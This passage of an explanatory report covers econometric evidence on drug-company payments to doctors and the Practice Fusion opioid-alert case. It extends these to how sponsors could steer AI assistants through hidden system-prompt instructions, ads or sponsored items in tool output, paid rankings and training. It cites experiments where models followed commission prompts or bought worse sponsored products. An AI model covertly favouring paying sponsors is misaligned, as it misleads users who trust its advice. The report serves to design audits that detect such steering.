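Researchers can also repeat the calculation for a placebo drug, one that the paying company doesn't sell and that its marketing shouldn't affect. If paid doctors' use of that drug also jumps after the payment, something else probably changed, such as the number of patients they see. A direct competitor is a poor placebo because successful marketing should reduce its use. A drug that doctors often prescribe alongside the promoted one is also unsuitable, because its use may rise with the promoted drug's.

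### Matching doctors who look alike

Matching is an older approach that doesn't need repeated measurements over time. Inoue, Tsugawa and colleagues (2021) used it in *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* to study 145,587 doctors who prescribed diabetes drugs to Medicare patients. In 2016, 51,851 of these doctors received payments connected with long-acting insulin, nearly all as meals with a median value of $15. The researchers estimated each doctor's probability of receiving a payment, called a propensity score, from sex, years in practice, specialty and medical school. They paired paid doctors with unpaid ones who had almost the same score, which gave 51,295 pairs.

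In 2017, the paid doctors averaged 134.5 claims (filled prescriptions) for long-acting insulin, and their matches averaged 76.8. The gap of 57.8 claims would estimate the payments' influence if the paired doctors differed in no other way that affected their prescribing. They almost certainly did, because the researchers hadn't matched them on how many diabetic patients they treated or how much insulin they already prescribed. Two endocrinologists of the same age from the same medical school can differ widely on both.

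Inoue and colleagues also compared how much each group's prescribing changed between 2016 and 2017. Paid doctors' claims rose by 4.4 and their matches' by 2.0, a difference of 2.4 claims, so about 55 of the 58 claims in the original gap already existed in 2016. The gap was also much smaller in two further analyses that used all the doctors rather than just the matched pairs. It was 3.9 claims after adjusting for each doctor's total diabetes prescriptions in 2016, and 3.6 among doctors with no recorded prescriptions for long-acting insulin that year.

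The smaller figures are better evidence, though they may be too low. The companies made the payments during 2016, and some of these doctors had probably received earlier payments, so the 2016 baseline would already include part of any influence. The researchers warn that some doctors may have attended company events because they were already interested in prescribing a particular insulin. Comparing payments in one year with prescriptions in the next doesn't rule that out.

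### Following the same doctors and patients

With more frequent data, a researcher can do an event study, which lines up doctors by the date of their first payment and estimates the effect separately for each period before and after it. A common form is

Y(d,t) = a(d) + b(t) + Σ β(k) · E(k,d,t) + error

Here Y is the prescribing of doctor d in month t. The doctor fixed effect a(d) is a separate constant for each doctor, and b(t) is a constant for each month that captures changes affecting everyone. E(k,d,t) is 1 if month t falls k months after the doctor's first payment, and 0 otherwise. The coefficients β(k) trace the effect over time relative to a chosen month before the payment. As in the earlier pre-trend check, the coefficients for months before the payment should be close to zero.

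With the fixed effect, the researcher compares each doctor with himself or herself over time. A cardiologist's preference for brand-name drugs doesn't affect the estimate unless it changes. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) applied this kind of comparison to Medicare patients in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*. An early version also followed patients who switched prescribers, and prescriber-patient pairs before and after a company began paying the prescriber. Spending on the paying company's drugs rose in both comparisons.

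These two comparisons rule out different explanations. A patient who changes doctors still has the same illness, so sicker patients are unlikely to explain a jump in spending, but the new doctor may always have liked the drug. Following the same prescriber and patient over time rules out that explanation too, though the doctor's opinion of the drug may still have improved around the time of the payment for some other reason. The estimated effect was small, at 1.6 percent according to Newham and Valente (2022), who compared the study's result with their own in *The Cost of Influence*.

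*Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) studied cancer drugs that doctors administer themselves. Prescribing of the promoted drug rose by 4 percent in the twelve months after a payment. The increase began sharply in the month of the payment and faded within a year. A gradual rise in a doctor's interest would not normally produce a sudden jump in that month, and a doctor who had independently decided that the drug was better would be expected to keep using it. The pattern looks more like the effect of a reminder, although a doctor who attended a dinner with one patient in mind could produce something similar.

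### Colleagues who received nothing

All these comparisons assume that the payments don't affect unpaid doctors. Agha and Zeltzer (2022), in *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, tested this assumption with anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots), several of which were new at the time. They focused on larger payments for services such as speaking and consulting, which go to few doctors but make up most of the money. An earlier version, Agha and Zeltzer (2018), shows that companies favoured doctors who shared patients with many colleagues.

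After such a payment, both the paid doctor and that doctor's peers prescribed more of the marketed drug. Over three years, payments raised prescriptions for the marketed anticoagulants by 23 percent, and the peers accounted for a quarter of that increase. When payments also affect unpaid colleagues in this way, comparing paid doctors with them understates influence. In the invented example, if half a point of the unpaid doctors' 2-point rise had come from talking to paid colleagues, the true effect on paid doctors would be 2.5 points, not 2.

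The peer result is hard to interpret because colleagues work in the same area and treat some of the same patients, and a representative who hires one of them to speak may well visit the others. Tracking each doctor's exposure over time controls for stable local differences, but not for a local sales campaign that starts when the payments do. Such a campaign would still be marketing influence, but it would reach doctors directly rather than through a paid colleague.

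### What a dollar of gifts adds to the bill

Newham and Valente asked which doctors respond most to payments and how much that response costs. They studied diabetes drugs in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont from 2014 to 2017, using records on 1,720 doctors. Vermont has banned most gifts to doctors since 2009. In the other two states, the typical doctor who received payments got about $30 a year, almost always as meals.

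The researchers first predict each doctor's payments and prescribing separately, based on the doctor's characteristics, patients and location. They then test whether doctors who received more money than predicted also prescribed more than predicted. An algorithm called a causal forest repeats this comparison within many small groups of similar doctors, so the estimated effect can differ from doctor to doctor.

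A simple regression suggested that each additional $10 in payments led to 1.9 more claims for brand-name drugs. Once Newham and Valente adjusted for patients' health, insurance, local diabetes rates and many other factors, the estimate fell to about 0.8. Targeting based on these measured factors therefore explained more than half of the original estimate. The average payment raised brand-name prescribing by 4.8 percent, though the effect ranged from 2 to 11 percent across doctors. Doctors responded more to payments if many of their patients had a government subsidy for their drugs, which suggests that doctors hold back when the patient has to bear the cost.

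*The cost of influence* (2024) estimates that each dollar of payments added $23 to drug costs and that a national ban on gifts would reduce spending on diabetes drugs by 2 percent. The first figure was $30 in the April 2023 version, which is a reason to treat it as approximate. Either amount is plausible because a brand-name claim in the sample cost roughly $500, so each dollar of payments would need to add less than a tenth of a claim.

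The estimate is causal only if no unmeasured factor changes over time and affects both payments and prescribing. Newham and Valente calculated that, to explain away the result, such factors would have to be three times as strongly related to payments as everything they had measured. This is reassuring about ordinary differences between practices, but less so about a doctor's growing interest in a drug, which no variable in the data measures well. Their records are also annual, so some prescriptions may have come before the payment, as in the study by DeJong and colleagues.

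### Rules that keep representatives away

A stronger design uses changes in payment that neither the doctor nor the representative chose. Ian Larkin, George Loewenstein and colleagues used rule changes at American teaching hospitals for this purpose. Slate's *Why Do Drug Reps Give Doctors Free Pens?* (2017) describes their study of 19 academic medical centres that restricted sales visits between 2006 and 2012. Vice's *Doctors Prescribe Cheaper Drugs When Hospitals Limit Pharma Rep Visits* reports that in April 2010, for example, Tufts University School of Medicine stopped representatives from visiting without an appointment or providing meals. The researchers analysed more than 16 million prescriptions by over 2,000 doctors at the restricted hospitals and by a comparison group of other doctors.

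Prescribing of promoted drugs fell significantly at hospitals that imposed restrictions, and Grennan and colleagues describe the changes as sharp. The targeting objection is much weaker here. Representatives may have chosen to visit doctors who already liked the drug, but those doctors would still have liked it after the visits stopped. If the visits had only followed existing preferences, stopping them should have had little effect on prescribing.

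Hospitals choose when to adopt such rules, however, and a hospital worried about industry influence may encourage its doctors to use generics at the same time. The new rules also tended to cover several kinds of contact at once, so the study can't separate the effect of free food from the effect of the sales talk. Many doctors outside teaching hospitals also work under quite different conditions. Agha and Zeltzer add on VoxEU that a hospital's rules only partly protect its doctors, who may still learn from colleagues elsewhere who take industry payments.

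Grennan and colleagues used the same kind of hospital rules to study doctors the rules didn't cover. When a large teaching hospital turns representatives away, a company has less reason to keep a big sales force in the region, so independent doctors nearby also get fewer visits and meals. The rules can then serve as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a doctor receives payments but is otherwise unrelated to what the doctor prescribes.

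Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of independent doctors receive meals in regions with lax hospitals and 40 percent do in regions with strict ones. If the drug's average share is 10.4 percent in the lax regions and 10.0 percent in the strict ones, the 20-point difference in meals has produced a 0.4-point difference in prescribing. Dividing 0.4 by 0.20 gives an average effect of 2 points among doctors whose meals depended on the local rules.

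Grennan and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to about 12,250 cardiologists and two brand-name statins, Lipitor and Crestor, in 2011 and 2012. The raw data contained no sign of influence. A company's statin made up an average of 3.3 percent of prescriptions among cardiologists it had given meals and 3.6 percent among those it hadn't. Using the instrument, the researchers estimated that a relationship involving meals raised prescribing of the promoted statin by about 32 percent for the average cardiologist. The increase was 54 percent for cardiologists the companies targeted and 8 percent for those they avoided.

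Targeting had hidden the effect of the meals in this case. The companies targeted cardiologists who had many patients, were easy to persuade, and would otherwise have prescribed less of the drug than average. The meals raised their prescribing to roughly the level of other cardiologists. The usual objection assumes that companies target doctors who already favor their drug, which makes influence look larger than it is. When companies target persuadable doctors who prescribe little of the drug, simply comparing them with other doctors makes influence look smaller than it is, so finding no correlation is not good evidence that influence is absent.

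The main weakness is that the method compares regions at one point in time. Strict hospitals may train many of the doctors who later practise nearby and teach them to be sceptical of expensive brands. Independent doctors in those regions would then prescribe fewer brands for a reason unrelated to meals, and the method would overstate the effect of meals. Grennan and colleagues found similar results with many sets of control variables, but only when those sets included characteristics of the local market. Comparing regions is therefore more fragile than following the same hospital before and after a rule change.

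### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of 1.6 percent and 32 percent can both be right because the studies measure different things. Studies with doctor fixed effects mostly measure the effect of another payment to a doctor who may already know the representative. Grennan and colleagues compare having a relationship with having none. About three quarters of the cardiologists who received a meal in one year received another from the same company the next year. Grennan and colleagues also cite estimates from the early 2000s that Pfizer and AstraZeneca visited each targeted doctor seven to ten times a year to discuss these two statins. If each contact adds a few percent and the effect takes months to fade, the total could plausibly reach tens of percent.

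The studies also cover different drugs. Grennan and colleagues cite Shapiro's finding that a sales visit raised prescribing of antipsychotics by 14 percent over the following year. The smaller estimates are more useful for predicting the effect of one more lunch, while the larger ones are more relevant to a ban on all contact. All of these designs have weaknesses, but not the same ones. A doctor's sudden interest in a drug could distort an event study but couldn't explain why prescribing fell when a hospital shut sales representatives out. A hospital campaign for generics could explain that fall, but not a jump in prescribing in the month of a payment. It is hard to think of one kind of targeting that would produce both results.

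### Information or persuasion

Payments that change prescribing don't necessarily leave patients worse off, because some useful treatments reach too few people and marketing may spread them. For example, Grennan and colleagues note that full adoption of the 2013 American cardiology guidelines would have increased statin use by 24 percent. A cardiologist who is reminded at a company-paid lunch to treat a high-risk patient could prevent a heart attack.

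The researchers tried to calculate whether the meals did consumers more good than harm. Their model includes a "decision error", the gap between what doctors and patients choose and what would be best for the patient. If there is no such error, the meals enrich the companies and harm consumers, because many of the extra prescriptions replace generics that cost patients about a seventh as much. If doctors prescribe far too few statins, the meals help consumers by partly correcting the shortfall. To test which case applied, the researchers compared the value of statins implied by prescribing decisions with the value of the additional years of life found in clinical research. The second value was much higher, so they concluded that the payments had benefited consumers.

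This is the most careful case for a benefit, but much of it depends on treating the whole gap between the two values as a mistake, which leaves little room for patients who refuse a daily pill because of side effects or because they don't want one. The comparison also assumes that nobody would replace the representatives. A publicly funded visitor who recommended generic statins might produce much of the same health benefit at a far lower price. The argument applies to a class of drugs that was both effective and underused, which many promoted drugs are not.

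Researchers can better distinguish information from persuasion by looking at which patients receive the extra prescriptions. Good information about a drug should increase its use in patients who need it and reduce its use in those it could harm. Agha and Zeltzer found that payments increased anticoagulant prescriptions both for patients whom guidelines recommend treating and for patients with contraindications (medical reasons to avoid the drug). The extra prescriptions for recommended patients may well have prevented strokes, but those for patients with contraindications are hard to defend as education, particularly since anticoagulants can cause dangerous bleeding.

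The cancer studies give little support to the idea that payments improve care. Carey, Daly and Li found that doctors who received payments began treating patients with a lower expected risk of death, and that spending rose without any improvement in survival. A drug can relieve symptoms without prolonging life, and patients at lower risk have less room to improve, but better-informed prescribing of cancer drugs should help at least some patients live longer. Mitchell and colleagues' denosumab research is more direct evidence of low-value care, because the same oncologists used the drug more in periods with payments even though guidelines didn't recommend it for the patients studied.

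The early version of the Carey, Lieber and Miller study used published trial results to compare the quality of the drugs doctors chose in four major classes. Newham and Valente list the published version among several papers that show no sign of better care after payments. They also worry about overtreatment of diabetes, which can cause dangerously low blood sugar, but they didn't measure patients' later outcomes, so they couldn't show that the extra prescriptions caused harm.

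The evidence on cost is stronger but also needs care. Inoue and colleagues report that long-acting insulin cost $71 more per claim among paid doctors. But they counted doctors with no claims as having a cost of zero, and the unpaid group probably had more of them. Dividing each group's average spending by its average number of claims gives about $358 for paid doctors and $340 for unpaid ones, a difference of $18. Most of the additional spending came from more prescriptions, not more expensive ones.

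Higher spending is the harm best supported by these studies. There is good evidence of inappropriate prescribing for some drugs, but little direct evidence that payments made patients sicker or caused deaths. Promotion could benefit patients if a treatment is effective and underused, but companies choose what to promote based on profit, so this depends on such a treatment also being profitable to promote.

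### Checks for an audit of any adviser

Auditors of human or automated advisers should start recording recommendations well before payments begin, because a single earlier measurement is enough to calculate a difference-in-differences but not to check for a trend. An auditor who starts after the first payment may be unable to reconstruct the baseline. The comparison group should face the same market over the same period, and the auditor should publish the original gap between the groups along with the difference in their changes. In the insulin study, the original gap was more than twenty times as large as the difference in changes.

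The auditor should also choose placebo products before looking at the results, because it is easy to find one afterwards that gives a reassuring result. The same kind of customer should need these products, but they should neither compete with the sponsor's product nor usually be used with it. Newham and Valente found that payments for brand-name diabetes drugs also raised prescriptions for generics that doctors combine with them, while the effect on other generics was close to zero. An auditor who had chosen one of the combined generics as the placebo would have wrongly dismissed the main finding.

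An auditor should find out who decided on the exposure and why. Random assignment is best, and experimenters can often arrange it for an AI assistant. If it isn't possible, a rule imposed from outside, such as a hospital's ban on visits from drug company representatives, is better than a sponsor's own choice of whom to pay. The auditor should also check whether the exposure affected the comparison group, and state whether the estimate refers to one payment or to a whole commercial relationship. As the statin example shows, the absence of an unadjusted difference needs as much scrutiny as a large one.

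Auditors need to measure harm separately. Before collecting data, they can list cases in which the sponsor's product would clearly be wrong for the person asking, as an anticoagulant is for some patients, and cases in which it would clearly be right. Better information is a reasonable explanation if payment increases recommendations only where the product is right, but not if it increases them just as much where the product is wrong.

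## How payment can reach an assistant's recommendation

In the drug marketing described so far, companies paid or visited the doctors who wrote the prescriptions. A company can also pay to influence the software a doctor consults, and the doctor may never learn of the payment. Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic medical records, made such deals from 2013 to 2017. These deals are the closest precedent for commercial steering through an AI assistant.

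### Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts

Practice Fusion gave doctors its health-records software for free and earned money from advertising and drug companies. About 30,000 medical practices used it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). The software could show clinical decision support alerts, which are messages that suggest a test or treatment based on the patient's record. Drug companies paid for some of these alerts and helped write them.

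Practice Fusion admitted the details of one such deal in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). The document doesn't name the drug company, but the department later identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, when Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes. Purdue sold extended-release opioids, which act for many hours and are meant for severe, lasting pain that other treatments can't control. Doctors had become more cautious and were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion's sales staff offered Purdue an alert that could counteract this, and estimated it would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. A manager told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue separately.

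Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert, and in January 2016 they asked for the options to include extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change. In a contract that took effect that March, Purdue agreed to pay $959,700. The contract also stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products.

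The finished program first prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. If the patient had chronic pain or repeatedly scored four or more, it suggested a detailed questionnaire about the pain. It then asked for a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine equally prominent entries, such as physical therapy, surgery and referral to a specialist. One entry was opioid therapy, with short-acting and extended-release drugs in brackets. Federal guidelines that both companies had read recommended trying other treatments first, and starting with a short-acting drug if an opioid was necessary.

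The menu didn't name any brands. Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83 percent of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it would gain from almost any increase in their use, even without being named. An auditor who counted the software's mentions of Purdue's products would have found none.

The alerts ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Practice Fusion reported to Purdue in December 2016 that prescriptions were shifting from short-acting to extended-release opioids. It later admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't. That comparison is weak evidence by itself that the alerts changed prescribing, because doctors with more patients in pain would see more alerts and prescribe more opioids. The emails are strong evidence of what the companies intended, but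 they can't show how many prescriptions the alerts caused.

### How the scheme came to light

The alerts looked like unbiased medical information, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in the civil settlement. Their commercial purpose was hidden, although researchers from Practice Fusion and Purdue announced in 2017 that they were studying a pain tool with the same features, the Los Angeles Times reports. Open Payments would not have revealed that purpose, because companies use it to report payments to doctors and hospitals, and Purdue had paid a software company.

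Prosecutors in Vermont first asked Practice Fusion for documents in March 2017. Their inquiry grew out of a case against another records company, eClinicalWorks, over false claims about its software, according to the law firm Bricker Graydon's *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*. Practice Fusion received five more requests after Allscripts bought it in 2018, then a grand jury subpoena in March 2019. Allscripts disclosed the subpoena in an investor filing, Miliard reports in *Allscripts subsidiary Practice Fusion served with grand jury subpoena*. The scheme might have lasted longer if prosecutors hadn't already been looking at medical records software for another reason.

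In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture for the opioid deal. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims over the opioid deal, thirteen other sponsored alerts, and false statements about the software's capabilities. Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid deal. It also had to publish documents about its conduct and get an independent organisation's approval for any future sponsored alert.

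NAAG's *CT State Settlement Agreement* (2020) gives the dates on which Practice Fusion entered the fourteen arrangements, beginning in November 2013. A researcher with those dates, the alerts' start dates and the prescriptions in Practice Fusion's system could have run an event study like those on payments to doctors. But the settlement made the dates public months after the pain alert was turned off.

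### Ads beside the answer and ads in the model's input

An assistant's answer depends on the trained model and on the text the model receives, which can include a system prompt, the conversation, search results and the output of connected tools. A sponsor can pay to change the model or that text, or can buy space next to the answer without changing either.

When ads have a separate slot, the software displays an ad near the answer but doesn't give it to the model that writes the answer. The recommendation should then be the same with or without the ad. Users can see the ad, researchers can record it, and the company's billing records show who paid. But the separation may not last through a whole conversation. According to an unofficial summary by Stellar Moments, ChatGPT has no information about which ad is on the screen, but users can press a button to ask about it. The ad's content would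 presumably then enter the model's input and could affect later answers.

Advertising text can also be in the model's input before it writes an answer. For example, a shopping tool might return ten laptops to the model, with one labeled as sponsored. The model processes that label as ordinary text and may repeat it to the user, leave it out, or treat the laptop differently because of it. The tool's output shows everything the tool gave the model, but the user normally sees only the answer.

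Some researchers have proposed auctions in which sponsors bid to influence the words of an answer as the model generates them. Qiu and Mei knew of no live assistant that had publicly disclosed such an auction by May 2026. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which the model first writes an answer without ads, and software then inserts finished ads between passages without changing the sentences around them. This design is much easier to audit because anyone could delete the ads and recover the original answer, whereas no original answer exists when sponsors bid on the words themselves.

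### Prompts, rankings and commissions

A company can make its assistant favour partners by adding a sentence or two to the system prompt, without labelling the answers as sponsored. Models often follow such instructions, as Wu and colleagues found in an experiment with airlines that paid commission. The evidence is in the prompt, which the company holds and can rewrite at any time, so an investigator would need its past versions. To an outsider, the most likely sign is a change in recommendations that reaches many users on the same day.

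A seller can also pay for a better position in a source the assistant consults, such as a search engine, a connected tool or a product feed (a file in which merchants list their goods and prices). The model may receive a ranked list with no indication that someone paid for the order. Qiu and Mei cite research in which shopping agents were sensitive to a product's position on the page and favoured products that the platform had endorsed. The assistant could therefore summarise a biased list accurately, and an auditor who tested only the model would find nothing wrong. The evidence would be in the search logs and in the contracts of the company that ranks the products, which may not be the company that runs the assistant.

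Commissions on purchases give the company that owns the assistant a reason to change the prompt, the ranking or the training, though they add nothing to the model's input themselves. The size of that incentive depends on how the rates differ. Suppose two hotels each charge $200 a night. If both pay a 10 percent commission, the company earns $20 either way. If one pays 15 percent and the other 5 percent, it earns $30 from the first and $10 from the second. To predict which hotel the company would favour, an auditor therefore needs to know each seller's rate, not only that the company takes commissions.

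Commissions leave traces in order records and often in affiliate identifiers, which are codes in a web link that the merchant uses to determine whom to pay. If an agent completes the purchase, the user may never see the link.

### Training and the owner's own products

A company could also train its model to favour a product, by adding favourable text to the training data or by rewarding answers that recommend it. The preference would then persist even with an empty system prompt and no search results. The model could also learn to recommend the company's commercial partners without anyone intending it, if the company trained it using data on which conversations led to sales but recorded sales only for those partners.

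None of the commercial features that Qiu and Mei found in companies' official documents works this way, so the route is possible but not documented. It would also be the hardest to prove from outside, because models learn to favor famous brands from ordinary text. An auditor could compare model versions from before and after a commercial deal, but new versions also differ in many other ways. The training data and the rules for rewarding answers would be much better evidence.

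The owner of an assistant may also favour its own products. Google, Microsoft and Meta all sell things their assistants might recommend, and they could promote these through the prompt, the ranking or the training. No sponsor would be involved, so comparing assistants is a more promising way to detect this than looking for payments. If Microsoft's assistant recommended Microsoft's software much more often than Google's assistant did, and the reverse held for Google's software, the products' fame could not easily explain both results, although differences in training text or search engines might.

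### Sellers who pay the platform nothing

Sellers can write web pages in ways that make assistants more likely to find and repeat them, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. Crossman and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which someone floods the web with reviews, articles and exaggerated achievements. If a patient then asks a model for the best retinal surgeon in Australia, the model might find what looks like widespread agreement.

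Outside manipulation can be commercial steering, but the company that runs the assistant earns nothing from it and may be a victim, so its contracts and billing records would contain no trace of it. An investigator would have to look at the pages the assistant retrieved, or at the training data if the model had already been trained on the manipulative text. Qiu and Mei match paid advertising with disclosure, owners' favouritism with antitrust enforcement, and outside manipulation with better security.

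Optimised pages also complicate research on paid advertising. A brand that starts buying ads in an assistant may improve its web pages in the same month. If the assistant then recommends the brand more often, the improved pages could be the cause even if the ads have no effect on the answers.

### The market in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By August 31, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, they had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This gradual expansion gives researchers start dates to compare.

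The ads appear below answers on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Advertisers describe the conversations in which their product may be relevant and set a maximum bid. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click. A language model interprets the conversation and picks out candidate ads, and other software removes those that break the rules or fit badly. An auction then chooses among the rest based on both relevance and price.

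OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. EconoTimes reports that the advertising models, services and code are separate from those that produce the answers. If so, an advertiser's bid cannot directly affect the answer. This is a good reason to expect little steering from the ads themselves, but the account describes the intended design, and the answers would still need to be tested to confirm that it works.

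The promise also covers only ads, so it doesn't rule out influence from commissions or from paid placement in sources that ChatGPT searches. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive telling reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model". A company could keep that narrower promise while changing the text its model receives. Neither statement implies that OpenAI does this, but auditors should test the whole product and not just the model.

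New formats may make the boundary harder to see. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The agent's purpose is promotion, so the main risk is that users forget who is paying for it. The payment trail is also getting longer, because advertisers can now place bids through two intermediaries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

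Google shows ads above and below AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, and in some countries inside them. Qiu and Mei explain that these ads come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns, with no separate bidding for the summaries. This makes it hard to separate the effect of advertising in AI Overviews from that of advertising on Google in general. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Microsoft's Copilot places ads below its answers and introduces each one by explaining how it relates to the conversation.

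Anthropic, by contrast, promises that Claude's users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that Claude will not include product placements the user didn't ask for. This commitment is broader than OpenAI's, but it leaves open whether Claude might favour Anthropic's own products or repeat an ad that reaches it through a tool the user has connected.

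OpenAI kept ads away from health topics during its test. But OpenEvidence, an AI assistant for doctors, is free to health professionals and earns its revenue from ads, often for drugs and medical devices, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, which summarises reporting by NBC News. About 65 percent of US doctors used it in almost 27 million consultations with patients in April 2026. Most of the doctors NBC interviewed checked the sources behind an answer only when the answer surprised them.

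Both this company and Practice Fusion gave doctors free software and took money from drug manufacturers, but that isn't evidence of the same misconduct. Practice Fusion let a sponsor help write the clinical advice, whereas an ad beside an answer can leave the advice unchanged. Even a small effect on the advice would matter at this scale, and doctors who rarely open the sources would be unlikely to notice it.

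Companies are also moving from recommending products to selling them. Qiu and Mei list checkout features from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, and a shopping mode in Meta's assistant. Perplexity says that advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products. Agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can take over more of the purchase. Users may never see the alternatives an agent rejected, so an auditor would need a record of the options the agent considered as well as the final order.

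### Tool servers that deliver ads to agents

Agents often reach shops and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call outside tools. An MCP server offers one or more tools, and whatever a tool returns goes into the model's input. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often public MCP servers advertise this way.

In November 2026 the researchers contacted 332,130 server addresses, and 101,363 answered without requiring a login. They read the servers' descriptions of their tools, sent generated queries to tools that only look things up, and had language models check possible ads. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57 percent of those that answered without a login. Of these, 226 returned ads in response to the queries, and the rest only mentioned sponsored or affiliate content in their descriptions.

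Only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 ads were explicitly marked as sponsored, and 42.2 percent gave none of the five kinds of information the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. About 65 percent of the links hid their destination, so an agent would have to open them to learn what they promoted. EasyList, a list that browsers use to block ads, matched only 4.5 percent of the links.

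Server operators had inserted at least 54 percent of the ads the researchers tried to trace, while the source of 42 percent remained unknown. Most operator ads were affiliate links, which may only earn a commission on a result that the tool would have returned anyway. The researchers attributed only 197 ads, on nine servers, to operators who had added sponsored items, which can change the agent's options. The study is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of steering.

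The ads also depended on the wording of the request. When the researchers repeated a query, the two sets of ads overlapped almost completely (0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1). The overlap fell by 0.40 when they kept the topic but changed the query's purpose, for example by asking where to buy the product. An auditor who asks only general questions could miss many of the ads that shoppers' agents receive.

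The figure of 0.57 percent is a lower bound, because the researchers couldn't examine servers that require a login. It also counts every server equally, regardless of how many users it has, so it doesn't measure how often agents encounter ads. The researchers didn't test what models do with the ads. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that servers attach a standard label to each paid item, giving the advertiser, the reason the item was selected and the link's destination. The software could then show the label to the user even if the model left it out of the answer.

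### Matching audits to routes

The simplest audit uses paired prompts, two requests that differ only in one commercial element, such as a sponsored label. A brand-preference baseline records how often an assistant recommends each brand without known sponsorship. In a live audit, researchers run simulated accounts to see what a real product shows its users. Detecting some payment routes also requires access to the company's own records.

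| Route | What the model receives | Where the trace is | Audit able to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate advertising slot | Nothing, if the separation works | Displayed ads, billing records | Live audit comparing answers before and after advertising starts |
| Advertising text in the input | The ad, perhaps with a label | Output of the tool or search | Paired prompts with and without the ad |
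| System prompt favouring partners | A hidden instruction | Past versions of the prompt | Paired prompts if the auditor controls the system prompt; otherwise a live audit around the date of a deal |
| Paid placement in results, feeds or tools | A list whose order someone bought | Search logs, ranking contracts | Paired tests that reorder the list, plus records from the company that ranks it |
| Commissions on purchases | Usually nothing | Orders, affiliate codes, commission rates | Live test purchases compared with each seller's rate |
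| Training that favours a product | Nothing | Training data, rules for rewarding answers | Brand-preference baselines for successive models, plus training records |
| The owner's own products | Depends on how the owner promotes them | Public ownership, internal instructions | Brand-preference baselines compared across companies' assistants |
| Web pages optimised without payment to the platform | The seller's text | Retrieved pages | Paired tests with and without the page |

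## Paired-prompt experiments

Researchers who study payments to doctors can study only the payments that companies chose to make. Someone testing a language model can instead pick the sponsor at random, ask the same question with and without the sponsorship, and repeat this thousands of times for little money. These paired-prompt experiments provide the best evidence so far that advertising can change what a model recommends. They are weaker evidence about the products people use, because the researchers invent the sponsorship.

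### Designing the test

An auditor first writes a set of cases, each with a request and the options the assistant can choose from. For example, a dog owner with $300 to spend might be choosing among four vacuum cleaners. Sponsorship is most likely to change the answer when several options are about equally good, and most likely to hurt the user when one is clearly best, so the set should include both kinds of case.

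The auditor then makes a second version of each case that differs in a single commercial element, such as a sponsored label, an ad above the question or a line in the system prompt about commissions. The auditor can easily change two things by accident. In the simulated shops built by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a low-effort setting bought the best product in 100 percent of runs, and adding sponsored placement alone reduced this to 63.3 percent. When the researchers moved a worse product into a sponsored slot, purchases of it rose from 0 of 60 runs to 48 of 60. These effects are large, but the slots were both labelled and near the top of the results, so the figures measure what a seller would gain from having the slot and can't separate the effect of the label from that of the position.

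Next, the auditor chooses the sponsor at random for each case, as Wu and colleagues did with airlines, so that a brand's fame can't be mistaken for steering.

The order of the options has to vary too. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites two studies in which reordering the answer options changed how models performed. With four products, four rotations put each product in every position once.

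An ad also makes the prompt longer and names a product, and either change could affect the answer even without any commercial element. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) cites research by Gourabathina and colleagues in which changes in tone, syntax and demographic details shifted treatment recommendations by 7 to 9 percent on average. The effect depends on the task. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that irrelevant extra text barely affected models in one set of tests, but that models choosing job candidates were highly sensitive to formatting and noise.

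The auditor needs a control prompt that replaces the ad with neutral text of the same length, preferably text that names the same product. Suppose a model recommends a drug in 35 percent of answers with no added text, 39 percent after a neutral paragraph about the drug, and 47 percent after an ad for it. The ad then raises the rate by 12 points over no text, but only 8 of those points are due to the advertising.

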